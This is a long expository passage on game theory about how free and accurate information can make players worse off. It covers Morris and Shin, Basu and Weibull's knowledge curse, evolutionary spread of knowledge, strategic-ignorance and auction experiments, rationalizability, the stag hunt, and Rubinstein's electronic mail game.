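In 2002 Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin found that public information can do harm even when people use it to estimate something they all want to get right. In their model, each person chooses a number and wants it to be close both to an unknown quantity, such as next year's inflation, and to the numbers everyone else chooses. They all see one public signal, such as a central bank's forecast, and each also has a private signal.

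The public signal has an extra use, because it helps a person guess what the others will choose. People therefore give it more weight than its accuracy deserves, and its errors affect everyone at once. Let *α* be the precision of the public signal, meaning one divided by the variance of its error, let *β* be the precision of each private signal, and let *r* be the weight that people put on matching. In equilibrium, the public signal gets a weight of

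*α* / [*α* + (1 − *r*)*β*],

and the average squared error of people's choices is

[*α* + (1 − *r*)²*β*] / [*α* + (1 − *r*)*β*]².

Setting *r* = 0.75 and *β* = 1 gives these figures:

| Precision of the public signal | Its weight in people's choices | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 29% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 |

Someone who cared only about accuracy would give a signal with a precision of 0.1 a weight of 9 per cent. People instead give it 29 per cent, which leaves them further from the truth than they would be without it.

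Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model supports transparency. Making the public signal more precise does harm only if *r* is above ½ and *α*/*β* is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*), which is never more than one eighth. For harm to occur, the variance of the public signal's error must therefore be at least eight times that of a private signal's error. A public signal is better than none unless *α*/*β* is below 2*r* − 1, so one that is as precise as a private signal always helps. A central bank's forecast is probably at least that precise.

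The harm also depends on how Morris and Shin measure welfare. They treat matching as a contest in which one person's gain from being closer to the crowd is a loss to others, so only accuracy affects the group's welfare. In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, matching is a real benefit, and the public signal never hurts anyone as long as everyone puts the same total weight on matching others.

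George-Marios Angeletos and Alessandro Pavan gave a more general account in 2007, comparing how people respond to information in equilibrium with the response that would be best for the group. In Morris and Shin's model, people care more about matching each other than is good for the group. In other cases, people would respond badly to the state of the world even if they knew it exactly.

Such a case can arise without private signals. Suppose two players each choose a number *a* and lose *a*² by doing so. The state *θ* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each player gains 2*θa* from their own choice, and 2*eθ* times the other player's number. If neither knows *θ*, both choose 0 and get 0. If both know it, each does best by choosing *a* = *θ*, and each gets −1 + 2 + 2*e* = 1 + 2*e*. Knowing *θ* therefore makes both players worse off when *e* is below −½, meaning that the other player's choice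 affects them in the opposite direction to their own and more than half as strongly.

That is how the knowledge curse works, in a game with the kind of payoffs that Angeletos and Pavan studied. Basu and Weibull cite Angeletos and Pavan's article among those in which public information does harm because people also have private information. This fairly describes Morris and Shin's result, but Angeletos and Pavan's account is broad enough to include cases like this one.

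### Knowing what another player will do

Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that players can gain when someone withheld information about each other's actions. Take a version of the Hawk–Dove game with these payoffs:

| | Second yields | Second fights |
|---|---|---|
| **First yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **First fights** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than a fight, each with probability one third, and privately tells each player what to do. Such an arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by departing from the recommendations, a requirement that Denti and Ravid (2023) call "obedience" in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*.

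A player told to fight knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 by obeying instead of 6 by yielding. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or fight, and gets an average of 4 by obeying but 3.5 by fighting. So both players obey, and each can expect (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

If both players could see both instructions, the plan would fail whenever the mediator told both to yield, because each would know it was safe to fight. The best average they could reach with both instructions visible is about 4.67 each, when each fights with probability one third.

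Here the players learn about each other's instructions, while the state of nature and the payoff table stay the same. The cause is otherwise similar to that of the knowledge curse, because in both cases knowledge removes a selfish reason for doing something that helps someone else. The farmers in the earlier example sprayed against a moth, which helped their neighbours, because they didn't know that it wasn't a beetle. A player here yields, which helps the other player, because the other might be about to fight.

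Seeing another player's move can also hurt the player who sees it and help the other. *Value of information in noncooperative games* describes two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing, the first can produce 6, because the second will then do best to produce 3. The first now earns 18 and the second 9. The second firm would like to ignore what it sees, but it can't convince the first firm that it will.

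### The psychological "curse of knowledge"

Psychologists use a very similar name, the "curse of knowledge", for a different problem. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, applied it to people who cannot ignore what they know when they estimate what less informed people think.

They first asked 51 students to forecast the 1980 earnings of eight companies from reports written beforehand. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual earnings added, and traded assets that paid out the first group's average forecast. The actual earnings didn't affect what the assets were worth, but both the prices and the traders' estimates lay between the forecast and the actual figure. One company earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. Its report mentioned that an acquisition had temporarily cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents. A reader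 who already knew the 1980 figure could easily think that anyone would have taken this into account.

Telling people the correct answer after each guess did not reduce the bias. Trading in a market cut it by about half.

This curse is a mistake in reasoning, whereas Basu and Weibull's players are harmed even though they make no mistakes. Camerer and colleagues point out that the mistake can help a group. The owner of a bad car may assume that buyers can partly see its defects and so lower the price, which reduces the adverse selection that rational use of private knowledge would cause.

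### Where free information cannot hurt everyone

In a zero-sum game, the players can't both lose, because one player's loss is the other's gain. A player also can't lose by becoming better informed. In *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021) confirm this for a very general class of signals. Each player's equilibrium payoff is the most that player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. A better-informed player can still do everything that was possible before, so the guaranteed payoff can't fall, even if the opponent knows about the information. The game at the mine wasn't zero-sum, and Ben's reaction to Ada's survey hurt them both.

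New knowledge does not lower the expected payoff of players whose payoffs are always identical, provided they follow their best joint plan. They can be treated as one person choosing everyone's actions, so the one-person theorem applies. The plan is also an equilibrium, because if one player could gain by departing from it, everyone would gain, and the plan would not have been the best.

Information can harm even agents who share the same interests if they don't play the best equilibrium. In an example from Denti and Ravid, two investors choose between two projects, one of which is better. Each gets 2 if they fund the better project together, 1 if they fund the worse one together, and 0 if they split. If they don't know which is better and always fund the same one, each can expect 1.5. If they do know, funding the better project together is an equilibrium, but so is funding the worse one,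 because an investor who switches alone gets 0. In that second equilibrium each gets 1, less than they could expect without the information, although both would prefer to fund the better project together.

The guarantee in *Positive Value of Information in Games* requires one pair of payoffs that is best for every player, and it covers the investors if they reach the good equilibrium. Bassan and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any range of possible payoffs in which no single outcome is best for everyone, there is a game with exactly that range in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. No weaker condition on the range of payoffs alone could therefore guarantee that information is harmless. Information can still be harmless in particular games that don't meet the condition, such as the one in which two competing firms gained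 from learning their common cost.

*On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) focuses on the person who has the information. This outsider, the "maven", knows something relevant to a game but doesn't play in it. The paper defines the "inducible set" as all the outcomes that the maven can turn into a game's only Nash equilibrium by passing on information. In the moon game, each player would pay up to 50 to stop a maven who knows the phase from revealing it.

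### How new the 2024 result is

In *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1999) already called it well known that information can have a negative value in strategic situations.

Public information can do harm even when nobody has private information, as in Eliaz and Serrano's example. Another earlier example is a card game that Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel credit to Bassan and his co-authors. One player guesses aloud whether a card is red or black, and then a second player guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best to name the other colour, and each can expect $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets $2. Public knowledge of the card's colour therefore lowers each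 player's expected payoff by a third. Hirshleifer's effect doesn't need private information either, as the coin toss shows.

In the card game, though, as in the coin toss, no other outcome would have made both players better off once they knew the state. The informed players in the moon game could both do better, but this feature isn't new either, because the same is true in Eliaz and Serrano's example. The 2024 article doesn't cite Bassan, Kamien or their co-authors. It adds to the earlier examples a condition that anyone can check by comparing two numbers in a payoff table, and an analysis of what happens as knowledge spreads from a few people to others.

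## Why individuals learn although general learning makes them poorer

Suppose nobody announces the moon's phase, and each player decides in private whether to look it up for free. That decision is a game too, and its payoffs follow from the tables for the two phases:

| | Second learns the phase | Second stays ignorant |
|---|---|---|
| **First learns the phase** | 3, 3 | 53.5, 2.5 |
| **First stays ignorant** | 2.5, 53.5 | 53, 53 |

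If only the first player knows the phase, both choose A in phase 1 and get 4 each. In phase 2 the first player switches to B and gets 103, while the second stays with A and gets 1. Their averages are 53.5 and 2.5. If both learn, they average 3 each, and if neither learns, they average 53 each. Whatever the other player does, learning raises a player's own average by 0.5 (the own effect) and lowers the other player's by 50.5 (the external effect). Both therefore learn, although both would be better off if neither did. Since 53.5 > 53 > 3 > 2.5, the choice of whether to learn is a prisoner's dilemma.

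The same is true in every two-state game that meets Basu and Weibull's condition for a curse. In state 2, B gives a higher payoff than A whether the partner is ignorant or informed, so learning is dominant when it is free. The curse means that both players do better when neither has learned than when both have, which is the remaining condition for a prisoner's dilemma.

### A population with two types

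Basu and Weibull extend the example to a large population in which a share *p* knows the phase and the rest do not. People meet in random pairs, so everyone has a chance *p* of meeting an informed partner. The expected payoffs are

ignorant: ½(106 − 101*p*) = 53 − 50.5*p*

informed: ½(107 − 101*p*) = 53.5 − 50.5*p*.

The informed always earn exactly ½ more than the uninformed. Weighting each type's payoff by its share of the population gives an average payoff of 53 − 50*p*.

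Both payoffs fall steeply as *p* rises. Informed agents earn more than the 53 that everyone earned before the discovery only while *p* is below 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Above that, they earn less than 53, but any one of them who forgot the phase would lose another half point.

In this example, ignorant players have no reason to change their behaviour as more of their partners become informed. A's own effect is the same against either type of partner, so A is their best action at every value of *p*.

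### How the knowledge spreads

To follow the population over time, Basu and Weibull use the replicator dynamic, a standard model from evolutionary game theory. Each type's share grows in proportion to the gap between its own payoff and the population average. The mechanism could be reproduction, or people copying those who do better. The informed earn (1 − *p*)/2 more than the average, so

d*p*/d*t* = ½ *p*(1 − *p*).

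If 1 per cent of people are informed at the start, the solution is the logistic curve

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + 99*e*^(−*t*/2)).

The share reaches one half when 99*e*^(−*t*/2) = 1, which gives *t* = 2 ln 99, or about 9.2. The length of a unit of time in days or years depends on how quickly people respond to differences in payoff.

| Time | Share informed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 52.5 |
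| 4.8 | 10% | 48 |
| 9.2 | 50% | 28 |
| 13.6 | 90% | 8 |
| 18.4 | 99% | 3.5 |

How fast the knowledge spreads depends only on the private advantage of ½, so the curve for *p* would be the same even if each informed player did a thousand times as much harm to others. By the time one person in ten knows the phase, the average payoff has fallen by only 5 points. Most of the remaining loss comes in the next nine units of time.

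Basu and Weibull describe being informed as an "evolutionarily stable trait". The informed earn more than the ignorant however many there are of each, which is a stronger condition than an evolutionarily stable strategy has to meet.

### When learning costs something

Now suppose that learning the phase takes a fee or some effort, such as studying astronomy, which is deducted from the learner's payoff. If the deduction is below ½, each individual still gains by learning, and if it is above ½, nobody does. At 0.49, everyone therefore learns and ends up with 2.51 after the deduction, while at 0.51 nobody learns and everyone has 53.

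Either everyone learns or no one does, because everyone faces the same cost and the gain from learning is the same at every *p*. If people's costs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only the half with costs below ½ would learn. The average payoff would then be 28, before subtracting the learners' costs.

Different payoffs can also lead only some people to learn. Suppose that playing B against A in phase 2 paid 104 instead of 103. Learning would then be worth 1 to someone whose partners were all ignorant, but still only ½ to someone whose partners were all informed. At a cost of ¾, people would learn until half the population was informed, because beyond that point learning would be worth less than it cost.

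The reverse can happen too. If B against A still paid 103 but B against B paid 3 instead of 2, learning would be worth ½ among the ignorant and 1 among the informed. At a cost of ¾, one half would then be a tipping point. Below it nobody would want to learn, and above it everybody would. (*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) gives players a similar choice, in which they can pay to find out how much cooperation it takes to avert a disaster.)

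### When like meets like

Random pairing is a strong assumption, because people tend to deal with others of similar education, culture or location. Informed people may therefore meet each other more often than they would by chance. Basu and Weibull measure this assortment by a number *a*, which ranges from 0, when pairing is random, to 1, when people meet only their own type. An informed player meets another informed player with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*, and an ignorant player meets an informed one with probability (1 − *a*)*p*.

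Putting these probabilities into the payoffs gives the informed an advantage of

½ − 50.5*a* = (1 − 101*a*)/2.

An informed player still gains ½ by using the news, but the probability of having an informed partner is now higher by *a*, and an informed partner lowers the player's payoff by 50.5. The two effects cancel when *a* is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Informed players take over the population if *a* is smaller, and uninformed players do if it is larger.

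Such a small amount of assortment is enough because the harm from having an informed partner is 101 times the gain from being informed. In the farmers' example, learning to identify the pest raises a farmer's payoff by ½ and lowers the neighbour's by 1, so ignorance does better only if *a* is above ½. These thresholds equal the degrees of sympathy at which an informed player would stay with A in phase 2, or keep spraying against the moth. Both kinds of threshold depend on how large a private gain is relative to the harm it does to someone else. Biologists call this comparison Hamilton's rule and use it to explain why animals make sacrifices for their relatives.

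In the moon game, either the informed or the ignorant take over completely, except when *a* is exactly 1/101. The two types can coexist stably only if using the news brings a larger gain against ignorant partners than against informed ones. In the variant where B against A yields 104, they coexist stably when *a* is between 1/101 and 1/51. If *a* is 1.5 per cent, for example, the population settles with about 48 per cent informed.

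Real communities surely sort themselves more strongly than the 1 per cent threshold, but this does not necessarily protect them from a curse this severe, because the calculation assumes that people who learn the phase start meeting other informed people. If people instead sort themselves by village, and one person in an ignorant village looks up the phase in private, that person keeps the same ignorant neighbours and gains the full ½. Assortment then gives nobody a personal reason to stay ignorant. It can help only later, if people copy the more prosperous villages or move to them.

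Basu and Weibull themselves raise another objection. The replicator dynamic allows the informed share, *p*, to fall, which is plausible across generations because informed parents can have ignorant children. But a person who knows something can hardly decide to stop knowing it. If *p* can only rise or stay the same, nothing changes at low levels of assortment, where it was rising anyway. Above the threshold, assortment can stop knowledge from spreading but can't reverse the spread. If a newspaper has informed 60 per cent of a moon-game population, the share stays at 60 per cent and the average payoff stays at 23, whereas the unrestricted model would return the average payoff to 53.

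Basu and Weibull conclude that a population can get stuck at any of a wide range of mixtures of informed and uninformed people. A small disturbance persists without growing, so if several newspapers each inform a few more people, the losses add up.

### Could the players agree not to learn?

Before the discovery, everyone in the moon game would vote to ban looking up the phase. Once the ban was in force, however, each player would gain ½ by breaking it. Breaches would also be hard to detect, because informed players act differently from ignorant ones only in phase 2, when they play B.

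If the others can notice and punish it when someone plays B in phase 2, they probably don't need to stay ignorant. They could learn the phase and use the same enforcement to hold each other to cooperation, which is worth 100 to each of them instead of 53. An agreement to stay ignorant makes most sense when learning is easier to police than behaviour, for example because learning requires an instrument that only one laboratory owns.

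### Secret and visible ignorance

A single player's refusal to learn can make others behave better only if they know about it. *Zoo of models of deliberate ignorance*, a survey of reasons for not wanting to know, classifies a case as strategic when getting the information would also signal to others that one has it.

In the moon game, even a public refusal to learn astronomy is useless. Informed and uninformed players each have a dominant action given their own knowledge, so their choices don't depend on what their partner knows. An informed player will choose B in phase 2 whether or not the partner has refused to learn.

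The mine case is different. Ben keeps investing if he is sure that Ada hasn't read the survey, and pulls out if he knows that she has. Ada can therefore raise her expected payoff from 2 to 4 by visibly refusing to read it. If she refuses in secret and Ben assumes she has read it, he stays out, her best choice is to stay out too, and she gets 0. Her refusal must also be credible, because once Ben believes it, she could raise her expected payoff from 4 to 7 by secretly reading the survey. Handing him the sealed envelope would persuade him better than a promise.

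Experiments suggest that people can learn to avoid information that would hurt them, though not always quickly. *Do people make strategic commitments?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2010) reports an experiment with a bargaining game in which one player demands a share and the other then responds. A responder who sees a greedy demand does best to accept what is left, so the first player can safely demand a large share. Responders could prevent this by committing beforehand not to look at the demand, and they learned to do so, but only after substantial time.

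*Strategic commitment to forgo information* (Kandel, Mugerman and Winter, 2025) reports a more direct test. Pairs of people saw two games, and each person chose whether to find out, for free, which one they were about to play. The other player learned of that choice before the game began. The players had common interests in both games, conflicting interests in both, or common interests in one and conflicting interests in the other. Participants recognised that forgoing the information could make the other player more cooperative, and their tendency to forgo it matched what the theory predicts for rational players.

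Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, found less evidence that people choose ignorance strategically. They let 384 people decline to learn how many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma they would play with the same partner. Staying ignorant could have signalled an intention to cooperate to the end. On average, 22 per cent declined. About 28 per cent did so when their choice stayed private and about 16 per cent when the partner learned of it, the opposite of what we would expect if they were trying to send a signal. Pairs in which neither player knew the length earned no more over the whole game than pairs in which both did. However, there were very few pairs in which each player knew that the other had chosen ignorance, so the experiment is a weak test of how well the signal works.

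### What bidders earned, and what they wanted to know

*When Curiosity Kills the Profits* (Jamison and Karlan, 2005) tested whether people earn less when everyone has more information, and whether they want the information anyway. The experiment used a first-price auction, in which two people submit sealed bids and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. The experimenters gave each bidder a value for the object, and the winner earned that value minus the bid.

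Suppose the object is worth 50 to both bidders, and both know this. Each would outbid any offer below 50, so in equilibrium both bid 50 and earn nothing. If neither knows the other's valuation, both bid less than 50, because a bid of 50 can't earn a profit and a lower one might win. Both can then expect to earn something.

In the first version of the experiment, 246 students in Durban, South Africa, played two stages of eight rounds. Their valuations were identical in half the rounds and close in the others. In the first stage, bidders who didn't know each other's valuations bid 2.93 rand less than those who did, and won 1.18 rand more per round. In the second stage, after many had switched settings, the difference was not statistically significant. Jamison and Karlan suggest that people who had already seen that the valuations were close kept bidding high even when they could no longer see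 them.

The revised paper, *When Curiosity Kills the Profits (Jamison and Karlan, 2008)*, reports a more careful version from Berkeley, with results for 105 bidders. They played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and were not told about earlier bids. Those without information on the other's valuation made an average profit of 8.04, 36 per cent more than the 5.91 made by those with it.

The informed bidders still earned more than twice what theory predicts. In equilibrium, the bidder with the higher valuation bids just above the other's valuation and earns the difference between the two. For the valuations that Jamison and Karlan used, this gives an average profit of 2.85 per bidder. Knowledge reduced the informed bidders' profits, but they competed much less aggressively than rational players would have.

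Before the Berkeley auction began, the experimenters explained both settings and asked the bidders which they preferred and how much the preference was worth to them, up to $10. A random draw then assigned the setting. Bidders who got their choice paid the amount they had named, and those who didn't received that amount, so misstating a preference was costly. Of the 105 bidders, 72 preferred the setting in which both bidders would know both valuations. (The paper's abstract gives the share as about half, but its results table lists 72.) Among these 72, those who got the information averaged a profit of 5.59, and those who didn't averaged 8.01. In Durban, 116 of the 246 students, or 47 per cent, had also chosen to know.

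Jamison and Karlan's preferred explanation is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown. Before the auction, the Berkeley bidders chose whether to bet on an urn with a known mix of red and black balls or one with an unknown mix. Those who avoided the unknown urn were more likely to want the valuations revealed, though the correlation was a modest 0.23. Bidders who liked round numbers also tended to want the information, which might mean they hoped it would save them some thinking.

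The Berkeley bidders who wanted to know the two valuations weren't necessarily making a mistake. In theory, ignorance is reliably more profitable only when the valuations tend to be similar, and nobody had told the bidders to expect that. A bidder who expected large differences could reasonably have wanted to see the valuations.

In the auction, unlike in the moon game, most of what the informed bidders lose goes to the seller, so society as a whole need not be poorer. Players in the moon game want to know the phase themselves but would prefer that nobody else did, whereas the 72 bidders at Berkeley chose a setting in which their rivals would be informed too. People with such preferences would vote against an agreement to stay ignorant, so no such agreement would be made.

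Experience might change people's minds. In Durban, 107 students played under both sets of rules and then stated their preference again, although this second choice had no consequences. Of the 62 who had earned more without the information, 68 per cent preferred to go without it. Of the 45 who had earned more with it, 73 per cent preferred to have it.

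## When the rational choice depends on what others believe

Players in the moon game have a dominant action both when they know the phase and when they don't, so they don't need to think about the other player. Yet Basu (2026), in the newspaper column that suggests artificial general intelligence could bring on a knowledge curse, describes the 2024 result differently. He writes of situations where "what is rational for one person depends on what is rational for others", in which a discovery can reveal something like a prisoner's dilemma.

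Each player in a prisoner's dilemma has a dominant action, which is best whatever anyone else does, so the rational choice doesn't depend on what others believe. The Hawk–Dove example in the 2024 article has no dominant action, so the rational choice there does depend on beliefs about the other player, but Hawk–Dove isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

The sentence makes sense if the dependence exists before the discovery and disappears with it. Suppose two states are equally likely:

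| | State 1 | State 2 | State unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 3, 3 | 8, 8 | 5.5, 5.5 |
| Only the first plays A | 9, 0 | 0, 9 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| Only the second plays A | 0, 9 | 9, 0 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| Both play B | 8, 8 | 3, 3 | 5.5, 5.5 |

Players who don't know the state want to match each other, so each one's best action depends on what the other will do. Once they know the state, A is dominant in state 1 and B in state 2, and each player gets 3, which is less than they would get from any combination of actions if they didn't know the state. Eliaz and Serrano's example works the same way with three actions.

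Basu and Weibull's condition for two states doesn't cover this case, because they assume that one action is dominant while the state is unknown. But beliefs about others can matter even under that assumption. Suppose A's own effect in state 1 is +3 against a partner who plays A and +7 against one who plays B, while in state 2 it is −1 and −5. A is dominant on average, by 1 against either partner. Now let a share *p* of the population learn the state. In state 1 everyone else plays A, so an ignorant player gains 3 by playing it too. In state 2 only the informed play B, so an ignorant player loses 1 + 4*p* on average by playing A. If *p* is above one half, the loss exceeds the gain, and an ignorant player should switch to B. In such a game, people who don't know the state need to know how many others do. Basu and Weibull give a condition that rules this out, and the moon game meets it.

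### What rationality alone rules out

"What is rational for others" has an exact meaning in game theory. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked how much an observer can predict from the players' rationality. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* calls an action justifiable if it is a best response to some belief about what the other player will do. The action is rationalizable if that belief gives weight only to actions that the other player could justify with beliefs that meet the same requirement, and so on without end. With two players, the rationalizable actions are those that remain after repeatedly deleting every action that does worse than some alternative, or some random mixture of alternatives, whatever the other player does.

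Suppose each of the two hunters from the stag hunt can also rest at home or visit the other. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only the first hunter's payoffs.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare | Second rests | Second visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **First rests** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **First visits** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

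Resting always pays less than hunting hare, so a rational hunter never rests. Visiting is the best choice for a hunter who thinks the other is probably at home, so it survives the first round of deletion. But a hunter who knows the other is rational knows that nobody will be at home and a visit will pay only 1, so visiting is deleted next. Stag and hare both remain, because each is the best choice if the other hunter makes it too.

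The first deletion requires only that a hunter be rational, but the second requires the hunter to know that the other is rational too. In larger games, each further round can require another layer of such knowledge. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) restates the general theorem that an action is rationalizable exactly when someone could play it while everyone's rationality is common knowledge. *Uncommon Belief in Rationality* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) proposes a more general method for players who don't all believe each other to be rational. In phase 2 of the moon game, a player needs only one deletion to determine the choice, and can make it without knowing anything about the partner.

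The theorem doesn't require the hunters' beliefs to agree. One hunter may go for the stag, expecting the other to help, while the other chases hares, expecting no help with the stag. Both act rationally, but the stag hunter goes hungry. This outcome is rationalizable but is not a Nash equilibrium.

### Sets of actions that hold together

Basu and Weibull (1991) studied this kind of game decades before the moon example, in *Strategy subsets closed under rational behavior*. A set of lists of actions, one list for each player, is closed under rational behaviour if a player who expects the others to stick to their lists never has a best response outside their own list. In the hunters' game, "stag only" for both players is closed, and so is "hare only". Neither contains a smaller closed set, so both are minimal. Basu and Weibull proved that every game with a finite number of actions has at least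 one minimal closed set. They also proved that such a set contains only rationalizable actions and that there is always a Nash equilibrium using only actions from its lists, though the players may have to randomise.

A prisoner's dilemma has only one minimal closed set, which contains each player's dominant action. The hunters' game has two, and one of them, "hare only", is a coordination trap.

Some minimal sets contain several actions for each player. In one of Basu and Weibull's tables, each player has three actions. If both choose their first action, they get 1 each. If both choose from their other two, one gets 3 and the other gets 2, and whoever gets 2 would rather have chosen differently. Any other combination gives them both nothing. The players can't agree on a specific pair of these better actions, because one of them would always want to break the agreement, but they can agree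 to avoid their first actions. Basu and Weibull think this agreement is more likely than one to choose the first actions, although nobody can predict exactly what the two will do.

Theorists usually justify the stronger prediction of a Nash equilibrium by assuming that players know each other's beliefs and know each other to be rational. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) uses two conditions instead. First, all of a player's plausible actions must be best responses to the same belief, whereas rationalizability allows a different belief for each action. Second, plausible actions must remain plausible when the players discard implausible ones. In almost all two-player games, any method of selecting plausible actions that meets both conditions selects the actions used in some Nash equilibrium.

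The mismatched hunt fails this test. Suppose stag were the only plausible action for one hunter and hare the only plausible action for the other. If we discard every action except hare for the second hunter, the first is certain to hunt alone, so stag is no longer plausible for the first.

Brandl and Brandt's conditions allow both hunters to chase hares or both to go for the stag, and leave the choice between these equilibria to convention. The players still need to share the understanding that plausible actions stay plausible. The result shows that the hunters can reach an equilibrium on weaker assumptions than theorists thought necessary, but it doesn't show how they can escape the bad one.

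### How much trust a stag hunt needs

*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) uses the same payoffs as the earlier example, so hunting stag is rational only if the probability *q* that the other hunter also hunts stag is at least three quarters. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects a payoff of 2 from hunting stag, and so hunts hare. Theorists therefore call hare the risk-dominant choice.

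The more people who must cooperate, the more each must trust the others. Skyrms quotes David Hume, who observed that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow but a thousand never could. Suppose a hunt fails if anyone is missing, and each hunter is independently 95 per cent likely to turn up. The stag is worth pursuing with five companions, when the chance that all of them come is 77 per cent, but not with six, when it falls to 74 per cent. In a group of a thousand, each person would have to be about 99.97 per cent likely to turn up.

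True news can push *q* below the threshold. Suppose lame hunters can only chase hares, and a fit hunter thinks it equally likely that none or 20 per cent of the others are lame. Fit hunters also doubt each other's nerve, so each gives a fit partner a 90 per cent chance of going for the stag. An accurate public report then reveals how many are lame.

| What the report says | Chance of company, as a fit hunter sees it | Value of stag, as a fit hunter sees it | Choice | Average payoff to fit hunters |
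|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 81% | 3.24 | Stag | 3.6 |
| None are lame | 90% | 3.6 | Stag | 4 |
| 20 per cent are lame | 72% | 2.88 | Hare | 3 |

Without the report, fit hunters go for the stag and average 3.6. With it, they get 4 after good news and 3 after bad news, an average of 3.5. The loss comes from the bad news, which leads them to give up the stag even though they would still have averaged 3.2 if they had all kept going for it. Their doubts about each other were mistaken before the report, since every fit hunter went, but become correct after bad news because fit hunters then stop going.

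Hunters are sometimes right to switch to hares. If they had learned from the report that 30 per cent of them were lame, hunting the stag would have yielded only 2.8 on average, even if they trusted each other completely. Two fit hunters who happened to meet would then regret having chased hares, but fit hunters would still do better on average by chasing them.

Assurance repairs the damage in the 20 per cent case. Once fit hunters are certain that other fit hunters will go, the stag is worth 3.2 and they go back to it. It does nothing in phase 2 of the moon game, where B pays 1 more than A even to a player who is certain that the partner will play A. (If the same two people play repeatedly, a prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt, as Skyrms shows, and assurance then helps.)

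The two problems also spread differently. In a moon-game population, a single informed person earns more than everyone else, so others copy them. A single hare hunter among stag hunters earns 3 while the rest earn almost 4, so hare hunting dies out. It takes over only if more than a quarter of the population adopts it at once, perhaps because they have all read the same alarming report. But more than three quarters must then switch together to return to hunting stag. Skyrms reports that when people occasionally switch at random, a population in this kind of model spends nearly all its time hunting hares.

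He finds that stag hunting has better prospects when hunters can learn whom to hunt with. Stag hunters then find each other and prosper, and others imitate them, as long as people change partners faster than they change strategies.

### The electronic mail game

Doubt can keep players from reaching the better outcome even if each knows the facts and knows that the other knows them. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows this with two players who exchange messages over a slightly unreliable network.

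In a version with round numbers, Ada and Ben each choose a safe or a risky action. Six days in ten are ordinary, and the rest are special. On ordinary days, each gets 10 if both play safe. On special days, each gets 10 if both take the risk. Anyone who takes the risk alone loses 20, and every other payoff is 0. Only Ada can see what kind of day it is. On special days, her computer automatically sends Ben a message. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

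On ordinary days Ada plays safe, since the risky action can't give her a higher payoff. If Ben hears nothing, either the day is ordinary, or it is special and the first message got lost. The odds are 0.6 to 0.004, so he is more than 99 per cent sure that the day is ordinary, and he plays safe too.

Suppose the day is special, and Ada has sent one message but received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, which had a probability of 0.01, or it arrived and Ben's reply got lost, which had a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The probability that her message got lost is therefore 50.3 per cent, and if it did, Ben has heard nothing and is playing safe. If Ada takes the risk, she loses 20 with probability 0.503 and otherwise gains at most 10, so her average payoff is at best about −5. Playing safe gives her 0, so she plays safe even though she knows the day is special.

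The same reasoning applies to Ben if he has received one message, confirmed it and heard no more. His confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than Ada's next message. If it was lost, Ada has sent one message without an answer and plays safe for the reason just given, so Ben plays safe too. This determines what Ada does after sending two messages, then what Ben does after sending two, and so on. On a typical special day the computers exchange about a hundred messages, yet both players still choose the safe action and get nothing.

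Their average over all days is 6, the same as if they had no computers and always played safe. If the day's type were common knowledge, they could get 10.

The confirmations prevent them from cooperating. If the network carried only Ada's first message, Ada could take the risk on special days, knowing there is a 99 per cent chance that Ben has received it, and Ben could take the risk whenever he gets the message. Ada would average 9.88 and Ben 9.96. Letting them check what the other has received lowers both averages to 6. Here, too, free and true information makes everyone worse off, but the information is about what the other player knows, and the players have no conflict of interest.

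*Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's conclusion to more realistic timing and to groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. The conclusion requires that messages can be lost, and delay alone does not have the same effect. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) describe two generals who must each start preparing at least an hour before a joint attack at sundown. Around noon, one of them sends an emissary who is certain to arrive but may take between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, so they never have common knowledge in the usual sense before sundown. They can still coordinate if the sender starts preparing when the emissary leaves and the receiver starts when the emissary arrives. Gonczarowski and Moses propose a wider definition of common knowledge to cover such cases, but say that Rubinstein's players don't have it even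 under that definition.

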